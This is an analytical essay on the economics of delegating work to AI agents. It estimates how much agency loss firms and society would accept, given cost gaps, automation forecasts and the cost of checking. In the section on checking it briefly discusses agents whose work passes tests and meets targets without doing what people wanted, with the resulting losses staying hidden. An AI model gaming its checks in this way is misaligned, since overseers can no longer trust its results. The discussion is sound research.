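| 50% | 25% | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 81% | 89.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 89.1% | 98% | 99% |

Cheaper agents raise the limit on the agency loss a principal accepts a good deal until they cost about a tenth as much as people. After that, the limit rises mostly when agents take on more kinds of work.

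### What the formula assumes

The formula is simple arithmetic, and no study has tested it. It assumes that the insurer keeps its budget fixed and gets more work done, but an insurer has a limited number of claims to settle. Suppose its claims staff cost 8 million dollars a year and the department is worth 10 million after paying them. If agents do half the work at a tenth of the cost, the insurer saves 3.6 million. The department's value rises to 13.6 million, so the gap is 1.36 and the insurer will give up at most 26 per cent of the AI-run value. Even if agents did all the work at no cost, the gap would rise only to 1.8, unless they also did the work better than people.

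The formula also assumes that value rises in proportion to output. A café owner who can get ten posters for the price of one does not get ten times the value, so her gap is smaller than the formula implies.

The remaining assumption, that the tasks cannot replace one another, makes the gap look too small. If agents can investigate every claim thoroughly for almost nothing, fewer disputes may reach the insurer's human negotiators, so cheap work partly replaces expensive work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is 0 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to swap. For values below 1,

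$$g = \left(1-s+s\,k^{\sigma-1}\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and agents do half the work at a tenth of the cost, the gap is 2.3 and the insurer will accept losing up to 57 per cent. If the agents cost nothing, the limit rises to 75 per cent. Both limits exceed the automated share of 50 per cent, which is a strict ceiling only when no task can substitute for another.

### Where s and k are heading

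METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and warned that the models are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a year by the middle of 2028.

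Longer task lengths do not directly raise $s$. Most insurance claims take a person hours rather than weeks, so their length does not keep agents from settling them. The harder claims need judgment, and Faisal reports that no model met METR's standard on judgment-heavy work.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show agents managing much shorter tasks, and he finds that the difference between these data and the forecasts is growing. His point about benchmarks is good, and he notes that METR is working on the problem. But the company data may understate what agents can do, because researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

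The company data are closer to what the formula needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If a project consisted only of the longer tasks, and researchers knew in advance which ones the agents could do, the maximum loss they would accept would have risen from 13 to 35 per cent in seven months. Success also varies with the type of work, at 79 per cent for tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for those that involve writing code to run finished models. Extra monitoring cannot replace that code, so the formula with fixed proportions is probably the better guide here.

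Estimating $k$ is harder, because researchers use agents more as they improve. The median OpenAI researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. If a researcher costs 4,000 dollars a day, adding the agents raises the cost to 6,400. If the researcher then produced twice as much, the gap would be only 1.25. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, which would make the gap larger.

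OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, that implies a gap of about 1.7. But the question was hypothetical, and people have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work.

The formula also gives the share of work that agents must take over to make research $g$ times as fast, which is at least $1-1/g$ if the tasks come in fixed proportions. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, which would require agents to do at least 47 per cent of the research work. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The minimum share therefore ranges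 from 9 to 66 per cent.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reservations from METR. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The evidence suggests that agents do a substantial part of AI research, but it does not establish how much, and it provides little information about claims departments.

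### When agents can do every task

If $s$ reaches 1, the formula reduces to $g = k$ and no longer has a ceiling. But $k$ then depends on how many machines there are to do the work and on what people earn, and describing that requires a model of the whole economy.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats human work as many small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all of them. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold as well as people can. Tasks above the threshold still need people, but it rises as computing improves.

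Labour is scarce and wages are high while many tasks need people. If there are $K$ units of machines and $L$ units of labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do a share $K/(K+L)$ of the tasks. The remaining human tasks are then too few to occupy everyone, so some people do the same work as machines and earn what it would cost to rent a machine instead. Output becomes $Z(K+L)$, where $Z$ measures productivity, and automating further tasks does not raise output unless the economy builds more machines.

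In one example with equal amounts of machinery and labour, full automation doubles output. With ten times as much machinery as labour, it multiplies output by 11. These are the gaps for society as a whole, which would therefore accept losing up to 50 per cent of output in the first case and 91 per cent in the second.

These examples start from an economy in which people do everything. A society that gave up AI would keep its tractors and spreadsheets, so its fallback would be better than that. Korinek and Suh begin their simulations with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks. The comparison in the table uses their formulas and starting values, but they do not report it.

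| Machines per worker, compared with the start | Output with every task automated | Output with people doing 39% of tasks, as at the start | Gap | Largest loss accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 10 times | 23.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 87% |
| 100 times | 230.5 | 3.2 | 71 | 99% |

If machines could suddenly do everything, output would rise by only about 31 per cent, because there would be too few machines. The gap would widen as the economy built more, because extra machines would add little to output in the fallback, where people would still have to do 39 per cent of the tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. At that rate, the number of machines would grow tenfold in about 13 years.

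Three other scenarios change how fast automation comes and whether it ever finishes:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year and output grows by about 2 per cent a year. Wages rise with it. After 20 years the gap between this economy and one that had stopped automating at the start would be about 1.5, and society would accept losing a third of output.
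- In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. The gap then widens as in the table, but sooner.
- In the "bout of automation", machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail remains. Wages collapse, then recover from around the ninth year as machines become plentiful and labour scarce again. People keep some tasks for good, so the gap keeps a ceiling at any given level of automation.

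*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these scenarios, attributes the differences to how much computing power human tasks require and how fast AI progresses. Economists can't settle either question by theory. By the same formulas, the gap after 20 years would be about 1.5 in "business as usual" but more than 10 in the aggressive scenario.

### What people's work would be worth

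In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens in the long run if AI can do all work and computing keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. He finds that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

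People still earn wages, because hiring a person saves computing that can be used elsewhere. But nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that could replace her. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

$$Y = Z(Q + C)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power and $C$ is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's work. Total wages are $ZC$, which stops growing, while output grows with $Q$. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero.

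Restrepo's results imply that people produced at most $ZC$ before AI. If society could go back to that economy, its gap would be at least $1+Q/C$, and it would accept losing at least a share $Q/(Q+C)$ of output. This is also the share of income that goes to the owners of computing. If they received 90 per cent of income, for example, society would be at least as well off with AI as without it, even after losing 90 per cent of output.

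The gap might take a long time to become that large. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations per second and a human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, all the world's computers could do the work of only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Computing capacity would have to grow at least ten-thousand-fold for AI to match a workforce of billions and double output. AI may need much less computing than a brain, in which case this would happen sooner. Restrepo also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach $10^{54}$, which would make the gap enormous even if AI needed as much computing as a brain.

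In this model, the fallback does not get worse as AI improves. Restrepo imagines people setting up a zone without AI and producing as they did before. Because they could always do this, workers as a group must earn at least as much in competitive markets as they did before AI, although some may earn less.

The argument works only if human skill and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete for them with an AI economy that can pay far more, and people's fallback can fall as it did in Mohseni's model. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, which helps people who own land or other scarce inputs but not those who live on wages alone.

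### Growth that feeds on itself

Some economists expect the AI-run economy to grow much faster than in these models. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, explains how this could happen. In standard models of growth through research, doubling all inputs more than doubles output, because research also produces better ideas that everyone can use. Growth has not kept accelerating because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. AI that can flexibly replace people would remove this limit.

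If AI workers count as capital, output is $ZK^{\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 1, the economy grows at a steady rate. When $\beta$ is 1.2, each doubling of capital raises output per unit of capital by 15 per cent, so growth keeps accelerating. This conclusion assumes that AI is a good substitute for people, that the economy can reinvest in more AI, and that returns are increasing, though the review also finds that explosive growth could occur without increasing returns.

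Trammell and Korinek survey the economics of AI that can do essentially all work and reach a similar result for production. If machines can make more machines without people, growth rises dramatically in nearly all the models. Automating research speeds up the change but may not be enough to cause it alone.

Research runs into diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together outweigh these diminishing returns: better technology in one area of research speeds up the others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a "singularity", the point at which modelled growth becomes infinite.

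Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 per cent that better AI software alone would keep progress accelerating, 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and 80 per cent for building more chips alone. These figures are judgments rather than results of a model.

Restrepo's model has no explosion even when AI does all the science. If computing grows at a rate $g_Q$ and $\beta_R$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, output grows at

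$$g_Q\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta_R}\right)$$

With computing growing by 30 per cent a year and $\beta_R$ at 2, output would grow by 45 per cent a year, which is very fast but steady. The results differ largely because Restrepo assumes that computing grows at a given rate, whereas in the explosive models the extra output pays for more computing.

This dispute matters much more for the amount a principal could lose than for the share of value they would give up, because the limit on that share is already 95 per cent at a gap of 20.

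Timing is just as uncertain. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

### Does a firm's own gap grow as well?

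A wide technical gap does not necessarily make an individual firm more tolerant of agency loss. Suppose an insurer spends 100 dollars to handle a claim with people and 10 dollars with faithful agents. If its rivals all use people and insurers are paid 110 dollars per claim, its profit per claim would be 10 dollars with people and 100 with faithful agents, so it will accept an agency loss of up to 90 dollars per claim.

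Now suppose its rivals adopt agents too and competition cuts the price to 15 dollars. Faithful agents would earn the insurer 5 dollars per claim and people would lose it 85, so its best alternative to the agents is to stop selling insurance. It will then accept a loss of only 5 dollars, though agents are still ten times as cheap as people. If $p$ is the price, $a$ the cost with faithful agents and $h$ the cost with people, the bound per claim is

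$$\min(h,\,p) - a$$

Competition can also raise the agency loss a firm will accept, as it did when the insurer could still earn 4 million dollars a year with human workers after its rivals adopted AI. This happens as long as a human-run firm keeps enough customers to stay profitable. Once the firm could not survive with human workers, further price cuts reduce the loss it will accept.

The price also depends on how well the rivals' agents work. If every insurer's agents have the same fault, which costs 40 dollars per claim, handling a claim costs 50 dollars in total, and the price has to cover that. Each insurer will tolerate the fault because its rivals bear it too and customers pay for it. An insurer that uses people could undercut the rest only if the fault cost more than 90 dollars per claim. The technical gap therefore limits how much customers can lose through the industry's agents,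 while how much of a fault a single insurer will tolerate depends on how its agents compare with its rivals'.

Lower wages would shrink the technical gap as well. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by about 64 per cent if every task is suddenly automated. If wages are the only cost of having people handle a claim, that cost falls from 100 to 36 dollars. An industry-wide fault could then cost at most 26 dollars per claim, rather than 90, before people became cheaper.

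In the long run that Restrepo models, people end up in the work where they save the most computing. Where AI does the same work, they cost exactly as much as the computing that could replace them, so a firm would have no reason to accept any agency loss. If agents lost firms 20 dollars per task, firms would bid wages up by 20 dollars per task, and workers would gain from the agents' faults. In other work, people would still cost more than agents. For example, a claims handler who could earn more as a nurse would have to be paid what a nurse earns, however cheaply agents settled claims.

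A single insurer could therefore go back to human workers cheaply, even when society as a whole would lose nearly all its output by doing so. The insurer can hire a few hundred people without affecting the going wage. If all firms tried to replace their AI agents with people at once, there would be too few people to do the work and wages would rise steeply, so the fallback each firm had counted on would disappear.

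## How strong is the case that the gap will stay modest?

A society would accept losing most of its output to AI agents only if machines did nearly all of its work. Several economists think that is a long way off, and some expect AI to change the economy little in the next ten years. If they are right, the largest agency loss society has reason to accept will stay small. A single company might still have reason to accept a large one, because forecasts for the whole economy average over much work that AI barely affects.

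### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which uses a version of Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

He starts from the simple office and cognitive tasks that AI could affect, which make up 19.9 per cent of the American economy. He assumes that companies will find it worthwhile to automate about 23 per cent of these within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. The average saving on that work is about 14 per cent, because AI saves roughly a quarter of the labour and labour is a little over half of the cost. The total gain over ten years is then

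$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66 per cent. This is a gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The estimate falls to 0.53 per cent if complex tasks are harder to automate, according to Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026). GDP would rise by more, perhaps 1 to 1.5 per cent, because companies would also invest more.

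The percentage that AI saves on a task is the largest share of the task's AI-run value that a principal would give up. If a task costs 100 dollars with people and 86 with AI, the same budget buys 1.16 times as much work, so the principal would give up at most $1-1/1.16$, or 14 per cent. For the economy as a whole, the limit is 0.66 per cent, which would be about 200 billion dollars a year in an economy with an annual output of 30 trillion, roughly that of the United States.

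A small total can hide large savings on a few tasks. All three rows of this table give Acemoglu's total.

| Share of all work done with AI | Cost saving on that work, and largest loss accepted there | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14% | 0.66% |
| 1.3% | 50% | 0.66% |
| 0.7% | 90% | 0.66% |

The first row uses Acemoglu's own inputs. The insurer's claims staff cost 8 million dollars a year, and on those inputs the same work would cost about 2 million less with AI. If its agents lost it 2.5 million, the insurer would have reason to go back to people. With the savings in the last row, it would accept a loss of up to 7.2 million, and the forecast for the whole economy would be the same.

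### The same method with newer numbers

In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected companies to automate about 5 per cent of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. He also argues that most research on AI's productivity benefits overstates them because it studies easy, well-defined tasks that aren't typical of the economy.

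Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that he called the 5 per cent figure "no more than a guesstimate" in a later essay. He conceded that models had improved faster than he and other experts expected, according to a summary by Inc. Russia, but he thinks the forecast is on track because few applications are easy for companies to adopt.

This defence is coherent, but it makes the forecast depend more on slow adoption and less on what the models can do. If better models doubled the saving on each task, companies would have to automate only half as much work as he assumed for the total to stay at 0.66 per cent. Only two of the forecast's ten years have passed, so low productivity figures today are weak evidence either way.

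*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats Acemoglu's calculation with newer experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It extrapolates the gains from larger models over ten years and estimates an average productivity effect of 175.1 per cent. Multiplying this by the 19.9 per cent of work that AI could affect and by labour's 57 per cent share of costs gives a total of about 20 per cent, thirty times his estimate.

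That total is too high for two reasons. It leaves out Acemoglu's 23 per cent, which assumes that companies will automate everything they could. It also seems to use a productivity increase where the calculation needs a cost saving. A worker who is 175 per cent more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, which cuts the labour cost of each task by 64 per cent. Correcting this brings the total to about 7 per cent, and restoring the 23 per cent as well brings it to 1.7 per cent. Newer experiments therefore raise Acemoglu's figure by a factor of two or three if companies automate as slowly as he assumed, and by a factor of about eleven if they automate all the exposed work.

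Other researchers who add up savings task by task disagree almost as widely. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which projected gains in labour productivity range from 0.12 percentage points a year, based on Acemoglu's work, to 3.5 points, from a 2023 study by Chui and colleagues. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated that AI would add 0.7 points a year to growth in total factor productivity. The table compounds the yearly figures over ten years and gives the share of output that society would accept losing. The comparison is rough because labour productivity gains include the effect of extra investment.

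| Estimate | Gain after ten years | Largest loss society would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| *Scaling Laws*, with the corrected saving | 7% | 7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 7% | 7% |
| Chui and colleagues | 41% | 29% |

Of Acemoglu's three inputs, the most outdated is his estimate that 19.9 per cent of work is exposed to AI. It covers simple tasks, and the best agents can now finish some projects that take a person a week. His 14 per cent saving is still plausible for broad categories of work. Developers in METR's second experiment worked 4 to 18 per cent faster with AI, though METR thinks this understates the benefit. The figure is far too low for narrow tasks, since agents can do the freelance projects they are able to complete for about a quarter of what people charge, a saving of 76 per cent. If that saving applied to the 4.6 per cent of work Acemoglu expects companies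 to automate, the total saving would be 3.5 per cent. If companies automated all the exposed work, it would be 15 per cent.

So the total cannot pass 20 per cent unless AI can do more kinds of work than Acemoglu counted. He thinks that will be hard because jobs involve varied activities. His example is an X-ray technician, who processes images but also takes patients' histories, organises records and talks to other staff. An agent that processes the images perfectly still leaves the other tasks to a person.

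### Weak links

Acemoglu's method adds up savings task by task. But if tasks depend on each other, making some of them almost free may bring little benefit. The insurer gains little from cheaper claim investigations if each claim then waits for one of its few negotiators.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold up the rest "weak links". They set the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, at 0.3, so that no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another. If a share $s$ of GDP pays for tasks that machines come to do in unlimited quantities, output rises by a factor of

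$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.3, and by only 2 per cent even if $\sigma$ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the cognitive work a person can do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. If machines did all of that work, output would rise by just under a fifth with $\sigma$ at 0.3.

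These small numbers depend on the assumption that nothing else changes, so the programmers and office workers whose tasks become free take up none of the remaining work. If they could all move to it and do it as well as the people already there, the exponent would be $1/(1-\sigma)$, as in the formula for a company that spends its savings on the rest of its work. The table compares the two cases when machines take over a third of GDP.

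| Elasticity (σ) | Output gain, nobody moves | Loss accepted | Output gain, everyone moves | Loss accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 16% | 78% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 125% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 70% | 406% | 80% |

For a whole economy, the truth probably lies between the two. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will keep for decades include rewiring old buildings, running a kindergarten class and caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. Few laid-off accountants could do these jobs well without training. But a company doesn't have to find other work for the staff it lays off. It can spend their wages elsewhere, so the last two columns describe its position better. Weak links therefore limit what a single company would tolerate much less than the first gain column suggests.

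The paper's historical evidence supports the argument better than a formula could. Since 1950, machines' productivity at the tasks they do has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stopped helping much, because the other tasks limited output. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic".

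Their account also implies, though they do not discuss it, that the agency loss a company would accept starts at zero and grows. A company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the gap at that moment is 1. The gap then grows as machines improve. If wages and the cost of capital rise together, then ten years after the switch the gap would be about 1.4 at the 3.6 points a year that Jones and Tonetti use for American business, and the company would accept losing 30 per cent. At the 9.5 points they use for the computer industry, the gap would be about 2.5 and the company would accept losing 60 per cent. Language models may not follow this pattern, because a new model can suddenly do a task for a tenth of what people charge, which makes the gap large from the start.

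### How slow is slow?

Jones and Tonetti simulate future growth at two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have in business generally, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

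The slow simulation is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. In the model, new ideas speed up automation, which produces more new ideas. Growth eventually explodes if a measure of this feedback exceeds 1, and the measure is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the slow economy would cross the threshold if its initial automation rate were 1.75 per cent a year instead of the 1.7 per cent they chose. Crossing it would change little for decades, but whether growth eventually explodes in the slow case depends on a rate that nobody can measure to a tenth of a percentage point.

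Critics mostly dispute the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 per cent, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones and Tonetti mark their March draft as preliminary, which may explain its lower figure. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their model with the work of Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would say the same of their own fast case. Both sides think bottlenecks matter until machines remove them.

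Even permanent bottlenecks would not keep the gap modest for ever. If machines did 95 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantities and people did the rest, the formula with $\sigma$ at 0.3 gives 3.6 times the output that people would produce alone, even if nobody moved to the remaining work. Society would then accept losing up to 72 per cent of that larger output.

A low elasticity also makes failures more damaging. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can cause very large losses. His examples are someone using a highly capable AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In the weak-links model with $\sigma$ at 0.3, the gap is tiny, since unlimited free software raises output by only 0.9 per cent. But a failure that cut the supply of software to a tenth of its normal level would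 reduce output by about half. Society would do better without the AI if it brought more than about a 2 per cent chance of such a failure each year.

### The cost of checking

Speech recognition shows why a small error rate can matter. Acemoglu has dictated to his computer since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. The latest version of his software has a claimed accuracy of 99 per cent, but the remaining 1 per cent can change the meaning of a sentence, so he rereads every letter.

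Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory around this problem. They compare what it costs an agent to do a task with what it costs a person to check the result. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the cost of doing falls. The cost of checking is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $t$ is how long it takes for a mistake to show, $S$ is the checker's experience and $w$ is her wage. A programmer learns in milliseconds that code does not compile, whereas an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad bet. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often tell early that something is wrong, but expertise is expensive. If a checker has twice the experience and three times the wage, each check costs 50 per cent more.

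Agents should do the work that they can do more cheaply than people and that people can afford to check. The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Comparing how much agents can do with how much people can check may not reveal these tasks. Suppose agents are cheaper on 50 per cent of tasks and people can afford to check 60 per cent, but only 30 per cent of tasks are in both groups. Companies that automate whatever is cheaper will then leave 20 per cent of all tasks unchecked, even though people can afford to check more tasks than agents do more cheaply.

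Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because people learn to check work by doing it. If agents take over junior jobs, fewer people will become experts. Experts who write down what they know also help to train the systems that replace them. An AI system used to check another may have the same blind spots.

How much an insurer gains from the gap depends on whether it checks the agent's work and what checking costs. Suppose an agent settles a disputed claim for 10 dollars and a person for 100. A faithful agent would need no checking, so the gap is tenfold whatever checking costs, and the insurer would accept an agency loss of up to 90 dollars per claim. If an experienced handler's time to check each settlement costs 60 dollars, the insurer should use the agent and check its work, for a total of 70 dollars. If checking costs 95 dollars, the total is 105, and an insurer that insists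 on checking should go back to people. It then gains nothing from the gap, and its accounts look the same as if there were no gap.

An insurer that skips the check has little idea whether the agent's mistakes cost more or less than 90 dollars per claim. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will deploy unchecked agents anyway, because each company saves money while others bear part of the risk. They expect the agents' work to pass its tests and meet its targets but still fail to do what people wanted. They compare this with Zillow, a property company whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses in 2021, building up hidden losses until its house-buying business collapsed.

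When checking an AI agent's work is expensive, cautious principals don't delegate, and the losses of those who do delegate stay hidden. Cautious insurers may also lose customers to careless ones, so I expect hidden losses to be a larger problem than missed delegation wherever mistakes take years to show.

The model probably exaggerates the bottleneck, though. It assumes that agents, even perfectly aligned ones, add to output only through work that people can verify. In practice, an honest insurance settlement is worth as much to a customer whether or not anyone rereads it. The insurer can also check a sample of settlements, or make a software company pay for mistakes. Catalini and colleagues themselves favour such warranties and insurance. They do not estimate how much agent work is too costly to check, so the theory does not quantify the gap.

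### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product and getting organisations to change around it. However fast models improve, they argue, this last step is limited by how fast people and institutions can change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in control and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, whereas Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of competent supervisors to shrink.

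Acemoglu also compares AI to electricity. Cities got their first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in the 1920s only half of factories and homes had electricity. He thinks AI could spread even more slowly, because companies must redistribute work between people and models and retrain their staff. Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks favour work a computer can mark. This also supports Acemoglu's view, since an agent that excels at such tests may still be of little use in a company's messier work.

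The evidence on Naam's point is mixed. Agents are succeeding more often on OpenAI's real research tasks, but none of the newest models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Slow adoption is also compatible with rapid improvement. If half of all insurers still use people in 2035, that will be weak evidence about the gap at the half that have switched to agents.

If an insurer adopts AI agents and its rivals are slow to follow, going back to people remains a valuable option, so the insurer can be strict with its agents for longer. But whatever slows adoption would probably also slow a return to people, which would make the insurer more tolerant of bad agents once it has reorganised its work around them.

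### What a modest gap would not settle

The case for a modest gap is strong for the whole economy over the next several years. Companies are adopting AI unevenly, people still do the parts of most jobs that agents can't, and productivity statistics show no surge. If Acemoglu's figure of 0.66 per cent of output is right, society should stop using AI for this work once agency losses and harm to outsiders together cost more than that, so a low estimate of AI's benefits is also a reason to tolerate less risk from it.

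Sceptics have a weaker case about single organisations, where some evidence is hard to explain. Some developers turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI, and OpenAI's researchers put a high value on keeping their agents. These people may be overestimating how much AI helps them, but then sceptics need to explain why so many experienced people make the same mistake, with some even giving up paid work. If they are roughly right, sceptics need to explain why the gap should stay large in AI companies and small elsewhere. The best explanation may be that some work is easier to check. Programmers can test most code within minutes, while an insurer may learn only in court that it refused a valid claim.
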